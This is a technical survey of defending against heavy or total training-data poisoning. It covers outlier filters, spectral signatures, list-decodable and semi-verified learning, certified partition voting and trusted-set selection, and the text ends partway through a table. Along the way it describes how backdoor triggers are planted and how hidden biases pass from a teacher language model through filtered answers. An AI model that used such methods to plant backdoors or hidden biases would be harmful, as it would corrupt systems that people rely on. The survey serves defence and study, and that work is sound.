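# Recovering a model from a heavily or wholly poisoned training set

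## What changes when most of a training set is contaminated

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that a model trained on them misbehaves. For instance, a spammer can poison a mail filter by opening accounts and marking thousands of spam messages as legitimate. Most defences assume the bad examples are few and look unusual beside the good ones, so a program can find and delete them. In some training sets, though, bad examples make up much or all of the data, and deleting the unusual ones doesn't help or makes matters worse.

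A training set can contain many bad labels without any attacker. Li, Yang and colleagues observed in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Distillation* (2017) that many Flickr photographs tagged "basketball" are group shots, selfies and pictures from before or after the game. An outlier detector discards the examples that lie farthest from the rest, but it keeps the selfies because they lie close to one another and form part of what Li and colleagues call "a significant mass" (they give no figure for the share). Ambiguous words cause the same problem. A search for "apple" returns both fruit and computers, and no outlier score can determine which group the label is supposed to mean.

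### Terms

Strictly speaking, poisoning is deliberate. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe it as injecting malicious samples into a training pipeline to induce targeted misbehaviour. Careless annotators do similar damage unintentionally, and the repair is often the same, so "contamination" here covers both.

Data sanitisation means removing, relabelling, reweighting or repairing training data so that a model trained on it behaves as if the data had been clean. Deleting the selfies from the basketball photos or relabelling them "selfie" would both count. Many authors use the term more narrowly. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses it to mean filtering out anomalous points before training, and the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) likewise ties it to the idea that poison typically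 lies outside the distribution of the rest of the training data.

The clean fraction, α, is the share of the training set that comes from the true distribution. If 300 of 1,000 photos labeled "basketball" show basketball, α is 0.3 and the contamination fraction is 0.7. Published percentages may use a different denominator. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) measures poison relative to the clean data, so 30% poison means 30 bad points added to every 100 clean ones, or about 23% of the mixture.

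Once bad examples are as common as good ones, the data alone may not be enough to tell which group is good. Side information is knowledge from outside the data that helps tell them apart, such as a rule that a basketball photo should show a ball or a hoop. Its most common form is a trusted set, a small number of examples that someone has checked, such as 200 of the photos, each confirmed by eye. The remaining examples are the untrusted set.

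Distillation can spread the information in the trusted set over the remaining data by training one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. For example, a teacher trained on the 200 checked photos could score the other 800, and a student could learn from those scores. The scores are soft labels, which are targets spread over several classes, such as 0.7 for basketball and 0.3 for volleyball. Li and colleagues used distillation, soft labels and a knowledge graph on the Flickr photos. A knowledge graph is a set of entities joined by named relations, such as "mammal" joined to "rabbit" by the relation "class".

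The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. For example, if a sticker makes a model misread 90 of 100 stop signs in the way the attacker wanted, the rate is 90%.

Researchers have mostly studied light contamination. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier work on hidden triggers usually poisoned 5% of the training data or less. That fits an outsider who must slip examples past the people building the model, but a malicious builder can poison everything. Outsiders can also poison a large share when each additional bad example takes little effort. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, give the example of industrial sensors. Plants buy them from a few suppliers and many devices share the same flaw, so an attacker who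 can compromise one can compromise the others with almost no extra effort.

### Four kinds of contamination

Heavy contamination comes in at least four kinds. They damage different parts of the data, so they need different repairs.

When only the labels are wrong, the inputs are still usable. A person or another model can look again at a selfie tagged "basketball" and give it a better label. The labels usually still contain some information too. Suppose that 80% of the labels in a ten-class set are wrong, with the errors spread evenly. Among the examples of any given class, each of the nine wrong labels appears about 9% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, so the right label is still the most common. If all the errors in a class go to one other class instead, that wrong label outnumbers the right one four to one.

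The order in which a network learns can also help. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) finds that a network first fits the correctly labelled examples and ignores the others, then memorises the wrong labels and gets worse on new data. Stopping training before the second stage would avoid that decline. However, the result is for a two-layer network on idealised data, and there is little reason to expect the same order when one particular wrong label is more common than the correct one.

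**Slightly altered inputs.** The labels are correct and the images look normal, but each image contains an added perturbation too faint to notice. A network trained on these images, called unlearnable examples, does badly on ordinary ones. In the notation of *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering* (2024), each pair (x, y) becomes (x + δ, y), where δ is small. Data owners can use this technique to protect their images from unwanted training. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) describes the standard setting as one where every training image is perturbed.

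*Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) shows that networks trained on four unlearnable datasets, in which each class had its own perturbation, learned the perturbations and very little about the pictures. Accuracy on unseen test images was 86% to 100% when each image was given its own class's perturbation, and 0% to 6% when it was given the next class's.

Altered inputs do the most harm when they make up nearly the whole training set. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) gives results for six methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Accuracy on clean test images was still 89% to 90% with half of the training images perturbed, and 70% to 82% with 90% perturbed. In the second case, the network could still learn a good deal from the 5,000 untouched images. Perturbing 90% of the images is therefore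 far less harmful than giving 90% of them labels that all point to the same wrong class.

**Hidden triggers.** A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted one in a CIFAR-10 model with 250 images, equal to 5% of one class. In one version, they changed a single pixel in pictures of planes and labelled them "bird". The model kept its normal accuracy of 92% to 93% on ordinary images but misclassified close to 90% of the test images that carried the trigger. An ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor because nearly everything the model does in normal use remains intact.

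The survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, distinguishes dirty-label attacks like this one from clean-label attacks, in which the altered image keeps a plausible label. A clean-label attacker has to put all the poison into the target class and may need a lot of it. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), two such attacks had success rates of only 48% and 2% when they altered a tenth of the target class, so the main experiments altered half of it. That is only 5% of a balanced ten-class set, but a filter that works class by class has to deal with a class that is half poisoned.

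Text generated by a biased language model can pass the bias to a model trained on it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a form of this called subliminal learning, in which a teacher model is instructed to be obsessed with cats and then writes continuations of number sequences. A student model trained only on the numbers sometimes acquires the preference for cats.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) extended this to ordinary questions and answers. Their teacher model wrote short answers under a hidden instruction to favour, for example, the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer in which a keyword search or a second model found a trace of the favoured subject. One answer that passed defines an API as "A software intermediary." Every answer in the set came from the biased teacher, but an individual answer need not look wrong. The questions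 are intact, and most of the answers are still useful individually. The bias lies in some pattern across the whole set that nobody has yet identified.

These kinds can overlap. The planes labelled "bird" carry a trigger and a wrong label at once.

### Why outlier filters need a clean majority

The simplest filter discards the examples farthest from the centre of their class. In the version that Koh and colleagues describe, the defender averages all the examples of a class to find its centre, removes a fixed share of the farthest (5%, say) and trains on the rest. The weakness of this method is that the average includes bad examples as well as good ones. Koh and colleagues considered at most 3% poison, and at that level the bad examples can hardly move the average.

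Steinhardt and colleagues measured what happens when bad points move the class centres that a filter relies on. They trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and designed the attack with the filter in mind. The filter removed points that were too far from their class centre, measured both overall and along the line joining the two centres. Given the true centres, which no real defender knows, it held test error to 4% or less with 30 bad points for every 100 clean ones. When the centres were computed from the contaminated data, the same amount of poison raised error from about 1% to 40%, though the filter was still safe with up to 5 bad points per 100 clean ones. A defender can get closer to the first result by computing the centres on a clean set that the poisoner cannot touch, which *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes is available.

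The other standard filter, spectral signatures, is for hidden triggers. Tran and colleagues train a network on the whole contaminated set and take its internal representation R(x) of each example, a list of numbers from one of the later layers. Within each class they subtract the mean representation and find v, the direction along which the examples vary most. The score of an example is the square of its position along that direction:

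score(x) = ((R(x) − mean of R) · v)²

The method removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times the suspected number of bad ones, and retrains the model from scratch. It works because the trigger strongly predicts the false label, so training amplifies the trigger in the model's representation. The same calculation failed on raw pixels. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still applies a version of the score to each participant's data in federated learning, where many parties train a model together.

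The supporting theory requires the bad share ε of a class to be below one half. It also requires the squared distance between the means of the clean and bad groups to be at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of each group in every direction. The first condition is needed because the group farther from the overall mean gets the high scores. If α = 1 − ε is the clean share and D is the distance between the two group means, the overall mean lies (1 − α)D from the clean mean and αD from the bad one. The bad group therefore gets the high scores while α is above one half, but the clean group gets them once α falls below it.

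A small example shows the change. It has 100 points on a line, all with the same label. The clean points are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the bad ones between 9 and 11. Unlike real defenders, the defender here knows exactly how many points are bad, and removes that many, starting with those farthest from the mean.

| Bad points | Mean of all points | Distance of clean points from mean | Distance of bad points from mean | Removed | Left for training |
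|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 0.5 | up to 1.5 | 8.5 to 10.5 | 5 bad | 95 clean |
| 50 of 100 | 5 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 25 clean, 25 bad | 25 clean, 25 bad |
| 80 of 100 | 8 | 7 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 20 clean, 60 bad | 20 bad |

When 5% of the points are poisoned, the filter works perfectly. At 50%, it halves the dataset but leaves the proportions unchanged. At 80%, it removes every clean point, leaving the defender worse off than doing nothing would have. Spectral signatures would rank the points in the same order, because a line has only one direction and the score is the squared distance from the mean. The rule of removing 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned points would delete the entire class once more than two thirds of it was poisoned.

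The median also fails in the last row, because it too lies among the bad points. Nothing in the 100 numbers marks the group near 0 as the good one, and a theorem in robust statistics establishes a similar limit when half the data is bad. A handful of trusted points near 0 would let us fix the centre there. In all three rows, every clean point then lies within 1 of the centre and every bad point lies at least 9 away.

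Filters can fail when well under half of the training set is contaminated. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested TRIM, which repeatedly fits a regression line and keeps the points closest to it, on synthetic data. It began to miss bad points at about 24% contamination, even though they gave it the number of bad points. They think the bad points pull the line towards themselves until the clean points have the larger errors. These filters therefore need at least a clean majority, and may need a larger one against a determined attacker.

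When the whole set is poisoned, a filter has no clean examples to keep. Draganov and colleagues used spectral signatures to filter their biased answers, trained GPT-4.1 Mini on what remained, and measured how often it named the planted favourite when asked for a favourite. The rates were 72% for Catholicism, 78% for Reagan, 65% for Stalin and 36% for the United Kingdom. When they deleted a random tenth of the data instead, the rates were 66%, 78%, 59% and 36%.

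### The order of work

The first step is to find out what kind of contamination is present and roughly how much, because that determines what can be recovered. Inspecting a random sample will expose wrong labels but will usually miss faint perturbations and clean-label triggers. Training a throwaway model helps with these. If the training labels look right and the model fits its training data well but fails on a few hundred trusted examples with the same kind of labels, altered inputs are a likely cause. A good score on the trusted examples does not rule out a trigger or a hidden bias.

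The defender therefore needs the trusted set early, and making it large enough is the main burden. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found published defences that assume anywhere from 100 to 10,000 checked examples. They also group the defences by what the defender already knows, which shows why the diagnosis has to come first. Deep k-NN, for example, flags an example when its label disagrees with the labels of its nearest neighbours. It is a strong baseline when the labels are sound but has no advantage when the attacker has changed them.

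After that comes the repair, and then a test of the repaired model on trusted data that played no part in the repair. Each kind of contamination forces its own decision:

- With wrong labels, the defender can get a second opinion on each example, from a teacher model or a knowledge graph, or can estimate how often each class turns into each other class and correct for it. The correction needs a stable pattern of errors between known classes. Selfies tagged "basketball" belong to none of the sports, so they favour the second opinion.
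- With altered inputs, the decision is whether to restore the pictures or to train only on the few untouched ones, if anyone can find them. Relabelling is wasted effort, since the labels were right all along.
- With hidden triggers, the defender can clean the data and retrain, or keep the trained model and remove the behaviour from it. Once the bad examples dominate a class, filters of the kind above tend to throw out the wrong ones, and repairing the model becomes the more attractive course.
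- With biased generated text, sorting good answers from bad is hopeless if they all come from the same biased teacher. The defender can keep the questions and have a trusted model answer them afresh, or train on the old answers and look for the bias afterwards. Draganov and colleagues recommend adding audits of the trained model, including its internal workings, to any checks on the data.

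## What can and cannot be recovered in principle

When a filter fails on a mostly poisoned training set, a better filter might still succeed. Theorists study the limits of recovery using a simple problem, estimating the mean of a distribution. A share α of the points comes from that distribution, and an adversary who sees those points chooses the rest. Results for this problem show where recovery becomes impossible, what outside help makes it possible again, and how much help is needed.

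### The one-half barrier

Suppose a dataset has two clusters of 500 points, identical in shape, one centred at 0 and the other at 10. One cluster is real, an attacker made the other by copying it, and the goal is to estimate the real cluster's centre. The data would be exactly the same whichever cluster was real, so a method that returns one number must return the same number in both cases, and in at least one of them it is wrong by at least 5. The attacker can make this error arbitrarily large by placing the copy further away, and collecting more data only enlarges both clusters. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) use this symmetry to explain why a single accurate answer is impossible once α, the fraction of the data that is real, falls to one half. At α = 0.2 the attacker can make four copies, which leaves five equally plausible answers.

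Classification has the same barrier. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) studies a setting in which each training example has probability η of being chosen by an adversary and is otherwise clean. Earlier work found that the lowest error a method can guarantee is η/(1 − η) if the model gives a fixed answer to each input. Blanc's algorithm halves this error by letting the model answer partly at random, and no method can do better.

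The formula can be derived from a case in which two candidate rules disagree about only one input, which makes up a share p of the clean distribution. Clean, correctly labelled examples of that input make up (1 − η)p of the training set. The adversary uses its whole budget η on the same input with the opposite label. When p = η/(1 − η), the two labels are equally common and the data don't favour either rule. Always giving the wrong label then produces an error of p, and a coin flip produces p/2 on average. With 10% bad data, these errors are 11% and 5.6%. With 50% bad data, p is 1, so the disputed input is the entire distribution and the best guarantee is no better than guessing.

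Both arguments hold only if an attacker plans the imitation. Accidental errors, such as wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes, can be much less harmful.

### A list of answers or a few trusted points

Charikar and colleagues describe two ways around the barrier. One is to let the algorithm return several answers. In list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008, a problem is (m, ε) solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth. For the two clusters above, the list would contain 0 and 10.

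The other way is to require a single answer but add side information. In semi-verified learning, the method receives n untrusted points, of which an unknown subset of αn comes from the clean distribution, and k trusted points known to come from it. In the example, one trusted point at 0.3 would be enough to identify the right answer. Ideally, k can be much smaller than the number of trusted points needed to solve the problem without the untrusted ones.

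For means, Charikar and colleagues prove the following. Suppose that the clean distribution has variance at most σ² in every direction, and that there are at least d/α points, where d is the number of dimensions. Then, with high probability, an efficient algorithm returns a list of about 1/α candidates, one of which is within a constant times

σ · √(log(2/α) / α)

of the true mean. Apart from the logarithm, the error is of order σ/√α. If α is at least 0.51, the list needs only one entry.

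The error does not depend on the number of dimensions. With α = 0.1 and constants ignored, the formula gives an error of about 5.5σ. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical clean point lies about 100σ from the mean, because small deviations in each direction add up. The best candidate on the list is therefore much closer to the true mean than a typical clean point, even though nine tenths of the data are bad.

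### Why poison that pulls hard stands apart

Bad points that resemble the clean ones can shift the estimate only a little. To shift it a lot, an attacker has to place bad points somewhere else, where an algorithm can separate them into a cluster of their own. The algorithm does not have to identify the clean cluster, because it puts an estimate for each cluster on the list.

Charikar and colleagues make this precise with a slow but simple procedure. They call a group of at least αn points stable if its mean barely depends on which members are counted: the mean of any part with at least ½α²n points must lie within ε of the mean of the whole group. Assume that the clean points form a stable group. The procedure then has three steps:

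1. Find any stable group and put it on the list.
2. Look for another stable group that shares at most ½α²n points with each group already listed, and add it.
3. Stop when no such group remains, and return the mean of each listed group.

With 100,000 points and α = 0.1, each group on the list has at least 10,000 points and any two share at most 500, so the list can hold at most 20 groups. The clean group must either be on the list or share more than 500 points with a group that is, since otherwise the procedure would have added it. In the second case, the mean of the shared points is within ε of both groups' means, so the listed group's mean is within 2ε of the clean group's mean.

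Searching through all possible groups would take exponential time, so the practical algorithm solves a convex optimisation problem. It gives each data point its own estimate of the mean and requires all the estimates to fit inside an ellipse, with a penalty on the ellipse's size. A bad point can move its own estimate far away, but it can affect the others only by stretching the ellipse.

For each point, the algorithm then checks whether an average of at least αn/2 other estimates would fit the point nearly as well as its own estimate does. For a clean point it usually would, because there are many other clean points. The algorithm lowers the weight of the points that fail and solves the problem again, repeating until the ellipse is small enough. Charikar and colleagues prove that the clean points keep at least half of their total weight throughout. To produce the list of means, the algorithm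 clusters the estimates and repeats the process inside each cluster.

### Exchanging candidates for trusted points

About log m trusted points are enough to choose among m candidates. A trusted point is more likely to fall near the right candidate than near a distant one, so the chance that the distant one fits better shrinks exponentially with each added point. This is fast enough to rule out all the distant candidates at once with a number of points proportional to log m. For ten candidates, a handful of points should be enough. In some convex problems, Charikar and colleagues need only one.

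Conversely, a defender with no trusted points can accept a list of answers instead. If a method succeeds with k trusted points, the defender can draw k points at random from the untrusted set and treat them as trusted. All k are clean with probability αᵏ, so about (1/α)ᵏ draws are likely to include one that is entirely clean. Running the method on every draw gives a list of about that many answers. With α = 0.1 and k = 3, the list has about 1,000 entries.

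Charikar and colleagues use this reverse exchange to prove that a trusted set cannot always be tiny. In their construction, the clean distribution is Gaussian, but the defender knows only an upper limit σ² on its variance. The attacker makes the whole untrusted set look like one broad Gaussian centred at 0. This broad Gaussian can contain a clean Gaussian with a different mean if the clean one is slightly narrower in the direction its mean has moved. In many dimensions there are exponentially many such Gaussians, so any short list misses most of them.

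The resulting limit holds for any amount of untrusted data. At α = 0.1, getting the error below about 0.3σ in d dimensions at least half the time requires at least (d − 2)/log₂(1/α) trusted points. In 10,000 dimensions that is about 3,000. Reaching the same accuracy from trusted points alone takes about 100,000, so the untrusted data could still greatly reduce the number of points that need checking.

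The error of Charikar and colleagues' method grows like 1/√α as α shrinks, while their lower bound for any method grows only like √log(1/α). At α = 0.01, these expressions equal 10 and about 2.1.

### The price of an accurate answer

If the clean distribution is a Gaussian whose spread the defender knows exactly, the narrower Gaussian has nowhere to hide. For this case, with variance 1 in every direction, earlier methods returned about 1/α candidates with an error of order √log(1/α), or about 1.5 at α = 0.1. No method can do better while the list stays polynomial in 1/α. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked whether a longer list could reach any chosen error ε. They prove that it can, with a list of size

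L = exp(O(log²(1/α) / ε²)).

They also prove that, for some datasets, any list that covers every plausible mean to within ε must have size exp(Ω(log²(1/α)/ε²)). This lower bound matches the upper bound except for the constant in the exponent, and neither depends on the dimension d.

The proof counts the means that the data could support. A mean is plausible only if a Gaussian around it, scaled down by α, fits under the observed density everywhere. If plausible means are far apart, they draw on mostly separate data. Each uses at least α/2 of the total, so there can be only about 1/α of them. Closer means can share data, so more of them fit, but Chen and colleagues show that their number is still limited. Earlier proofs relied on finding a group that shares about α²n points with the clean data, as in the procedure above. That overlap is not enough to tell the clean distribution from an unrepresentative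 slice of it, whose mean may be quite different.

Chen and colleagues use this to show that about log L / ε² trusted points are enough to pick an answer from the list with an error of at most ε. The table works this out for α = 0.1 and 10,000 dimensions, with every unknown constant set to 1. With trusted data alone, the average of N points has an error of about √(d/N), so an error of ε takes d/ε² points.

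| Target error ε | List size L | Trusted points, with untrusted data | Trusted points alone | Untrusted points required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 200 | about 5 | 10,000 | about 10^87 |
| 0.5 | about 1.6 billion | about 85 | 40,000 | a number with about 700 million digits |
| 0.25 | about 10^37 | about 1,400 | 160,000 | a number with about 10^36 digits |

At ε = 0.5, the untrusted data would cut the checking from 40,000 points to 85, but the last column makes this saving unusable. The theorem requires d^O(log L) + exp(L) untrusted points. At ε = 0.5 the first term alone is about 10^85, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the second is vastly larger. The running time is d^O(log L) plus a double exponential in log L. Chen and colleagues correctly call this polynomial for fixed α and ε, because the exponent then doesn't change as d grows. Here, though, the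 exponent is about 21.

The older guarantee for means requires much less data. It needs about d/α untrusted points, or 100,000 in this example, and a few trusted points to choose among roughly ten candidates. The resulting error bound is about 5.5σ, which about 330 trusted points would achieve alone. The saving in trusted points is modest, and the constants hidden in the theorem could eliminate it.

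### When heavily corrupted data are worth using

*Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) studies when a defender with a trusted set should ignore all other data. In its model, each point i has its own known probability λᵢ of being corrupt. Semi-verified learning is the special case in which λᵢ is 0 for a few points and close to 1 for the rest. If every λᵢ is at least one half, estimation is impossible in general.

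For distributions confined to a ball of fixed radius, they find the best possible squared error up to a constant factor. It is proportional to the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

1/N(t) + t²,

where N(t) is the number of points with a corruption rate of at most t. The optimal method can pick the best threshold, average the points below it and discard the others. With 100 trusted points and 100,000 points that are 90% corrupt, using only the trusted points gives 0.01, and including the others gives 0.81. The large dataset would start to help only if its corruption rate were below about 10%.

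High-dimensional Gaussians are different because a small trusted set leaves so much uncertainty about them that even very dirty data can reduce it. Chaudhuri and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on squared error differ by a factor of √d, or 100 in 10,000 dimensions, and apply only when there are enough relatively clean points. They suspect that weighting each point by its reliability would work better than using a cut-off. The best achievable rate for semi-verified learning is still unknown.

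### Crowds in which most workers are wrong

The clean fraction can be far smaller if each source contributes several answers. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider n yes-or-no items and a large number of reviewers, each of whom judges r items at random. A share α of the reviewers are good and get each item wrong independently with probability p. The others may coordinate their answers to mislead. The learner also knows the true values of a few random items. Nearly all the other values are then recoverable if

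α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ.

If good reviewers never err and each judges ten items, having more than 1 good reviewer in every 1,024 is enough. If they err 10% of the time, more than about 1 in every 357 reviewers must be good.

The threshold comes from counting answer patterns. Ten yes-or-no items have 1,024 possible patterns. When α exceeds the threshold, the good reviewers alone bring the true pattern's share above 1/1,024. At least one other pattern must fall below that share, and the learner can rule it out. Doing this for every group of ten items leaves only a few broadly different overall solutions, and the learner can use the known values to pick the right one. At or below the threshold, the bad reviewers can make all the patterns equally common, so that the dataset contains no information.

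The number of reviewers is again the obstacle, because the method needs about nʳ of them for every group of items to have enough. With 1,000 items, that is 10^30 reviewers if each reviews ten items, and a billion if each reviews three. The number of known values needed does not depend on n, but it grows like 2²ʳ, which exceeds a million at r = 10. Meister and Valiant show that a few hundred known values could be enough in principle, but their argument seems to need a running time of at least nʳ.

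The demands are much more realistic if several workers can label the same example. In *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, Zeng and Shen (2023) allow most workers to be adversarial but assume that the inputs are genuine. A majority vote would make the labels worse in this setting. Zeng and Shen cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

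Their method uses the size of the majority. If 80% of workers are hostile and the good ones err at most 1% of the time, a wrong answer can get at most about 80.2% of the votes, so the learner can accept any answer with a larger majority. When the majority is smaller, a trusted expert labels the example and the learner drops the workers who got it wrong, who make up at least about a fifth of the crowd. The hostile workers must therefore either answer correctly or lose a large part of their number.

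Zeng and Shen prove that the number of expert labels needed depends on α, the fraction of good workers, but not on the size of the dataset. The crowd needs to supply only a constant multiple of the labels that a perfect crowd would. The good workers' error rate must be below α/16, a strict limit that comes to 1.25% when 80% of workers are hostile. The method also requires knowing which worker gave which label and being able to ask those workers for more, which is rarely possible with a dataset scraped years ago.

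### Certificates from voting

The guarantees of Charikar and colleagues cover means and other convex problems, but not deep networks. A convex problem has no poor local minimum where an optimiser could get stuck, while a deep network's training loss has many. Even for convex problems, the guarantee can be uninformative. For linear classification, it limits the excess loss to a constant times 1/√α, and 1/√α is about 3.2 at α = 0.1. A model that ignores its input has a loss of only 0.69.

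Voting over partitions does give guarantees for deep networks. In the version by Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, a fixed function of each example's own content assigns it to one of k partitions. The defender trains a separate network on each partition, and the networks vote on every test input. Adding or deleting one training example changes one partition and so at most one vote. If the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result is certain to survive

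(n₁ − n₂)/2

insertions or deletions, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Altering an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion.

The lead cannot exceed k, so the certificate cannot exceed k/2. With 250 partitions, the vote can tolerate at most 125 poisoned examples, whether the training set has ten thousand or ten million. More partitions raise the ceiling but leave less data for each network. Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10. Their second variant defends only against changed labels, and lets every network learn from all the images without using their labels. The median certificate in the table is the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correct and certified.

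| Partitions | Highest possible certificate | Any poisoning: accuracy | Any poisoning: median certificate | Changed labels only: accuracy | Changed labels only: median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 125 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

The best result here withstands 392 changed labels, less than 1% of the 50,000 in the training set. To withstand insertions equal to 10% of the data, k, the number of networks, would have to be at least a fifth of the number of examples, which would leave each network about five examples to learn from, or one if the insertions were near 50%.

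Learning from so few labels is possible only when the task is very easy. On handwritten 1s and 7s, a specialised form of the label-only variant kept 95.5% accuracy with a certificate for 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007, or 46%. The images serve as side information here, since the two digits presumably form separate groups even without labels, and the labels are needed only to identify which group is which digit.

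Later versions use the votes more efficiently but do not change the scale. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the partitions overlap in a structured way. Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues add a second round of voting between the two leading classes in *Run-Off Election* (2023). They report that a boosted version improves on the previous best by about 12% to 27%.

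*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many label changes each network can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change its vote. This can raise the certificate above k/2, but only for changed labels. Splitting the data reduces accuracy even more in graphs, where labels and links are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that plain partitioning into 100 parts cut accuracy to just over 20% on one citation dataset. Semi-supervised learning restored it to between 70% and 80% in most cases.

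*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. For a task that takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, the limit would be about 0.1% of the training data, and a defender facing more poison than that would need side information. If the conjecture holds, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

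### When no example is clean

None of these guarantees applies at α = 0, when the untrusted data contains no clean points. The error bound σ/√α and the list length (1/α)ᵏ both become infinite, and a trusted set has nothing clean to match. Training on the trusted set alone is the only approach that is safe against every possible corruption.

This advice is often too pessimistic, because the theorems allow bad points to be anything. In them, a photograph with an invisible perturbation counts the same as one replaced with static. Real corruption usually follows a rule and leaves something intact. In unlearnable examples, the picture is still there under the perturbation, and in text from a biased teacher, the questions are sound.

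Correct labels can also be recovered from wrong ones if the pattern of errors is known and invertible. Suppose someone has moved every label in a ten-class set one place along the list, so that planes are labelled "car" and cars "bird". No label is right, but a defender who knows that all the labels moved by the same number of places can work out that number from one trusted example and restore the whole set. If the person had instead replaced every label with "plane", about a tenth of the labels in a balanced set would be right (α ≈ 0.1). But the labels would contain no information about the original ones, so no method could restore them without looking at the pictures again.

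## Choosing and checking a small trusted set

A defender can use a trusted set to identify the good part of a contaminated dataset, but only if the trusted set itself is clean. In theory, a handful of verified points may be enough. Published defences usually assume many more, and few papers discuss how a defender would obtain them. The defender has to decide where the examples come from, how many to collect, how to spread them over the classes and how to check them.

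### Sources

The safest source is one the poisoner could not reach, such as a company's own photographs or a copy of the data from before the attack. For systems built on user data, *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) suggests taking examples from users with a good record.

Builders of very large image collections often start from a curated core. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how the training data for the image model DINOv2 grew from images in curated collections such as ImageNet. A program searched 1.2 billion web images for similar ones, and the final set had 142 million. Only the original curated images belong in a trusted set, because a poisoned image with a faint perturbation can look very similar to a clean one.

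If there is no outside source, people can inspect a random sample of the untrusted set. These examples come from the right cameras, periods and subjects, whereas outside images may differ from the clean data in ways that a filter misclassifies as poison. But heavy contamination means many more inspections. When 90% of the data is bad, collecting 100 clean images takes about 1,000 inspections, even if the inspectors never make a mistake. If an image's only fault is its label, they can correct the label and add the image to the trusted set.

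### How many examples

The trusted sets that published defences use differ in size by a factor of 100. Some defences use 100 examples and others 1,000. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* that defences that repair a model with clean data typically assume they have 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. De-Pois uses 20% by default, or 10,000 images.

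De-Pois needs so many trusted examples because it trains generative models on them. One model learns to produce synthetic examples that resemble the trusted ones, and these are added until the clean set is as large as the original training set. Chen and colleagues then train a second generator together with a critic, a network that scores how much an example resembles this enlarged clean set. They remove any training example that scores more than 1.96 standard deviations below the enlarged set's average.

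They measured how often this procedure correctly classified examples as clean or poisoned, with 20 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. In an attack on CIFAR-10 that left the labels intact, accuracy was 93% when the trusted share was 30%, 87% when it was 20%, and 76% when it was 5%. In a label-flipping attack on a simple two-class dataset, accuracy fell only from 93% with the largest trusted share to 89% with the smallest.

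In a further test on three datasets, average accuracy fell from about 90% to 70% as the trusted share shrank from 5% to 0.5%. This average is hard to interpret because two of the datasets are tiny. At 0.5%, the trusted set was 250 images for CIFAR-10 but only about three to five examples for the other two.

The number of classes is often a better guide to how many trusted images are needed than a percentage of the training set. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 trusted images per class, which comes to 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. In tests with 3 to 50 images per class, the share of poisons found rose little beyond about 30.

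Yang and colleagues' method approximates the network's internal representation of each suspect image as a weighted average of the trusted images in its class, then looks for a remaining difference that many suspect images share. On CIFAR-10, it found 99.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. When they instead compared each image with only its nearest trusted image, they found just 18% of the poisoned images. Improving how a method uses its trusted images may therefore take less work than collecting more of them.

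### How pure the set must be

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five defences that rely on a trusted set by adding poisoned examples to that set.

| Defence | Purpose | Trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Poison added | Result with poison | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find images with triggers | 100 | Poisons found | 99.95% | 1 (1%) | 3.1% | 50% |
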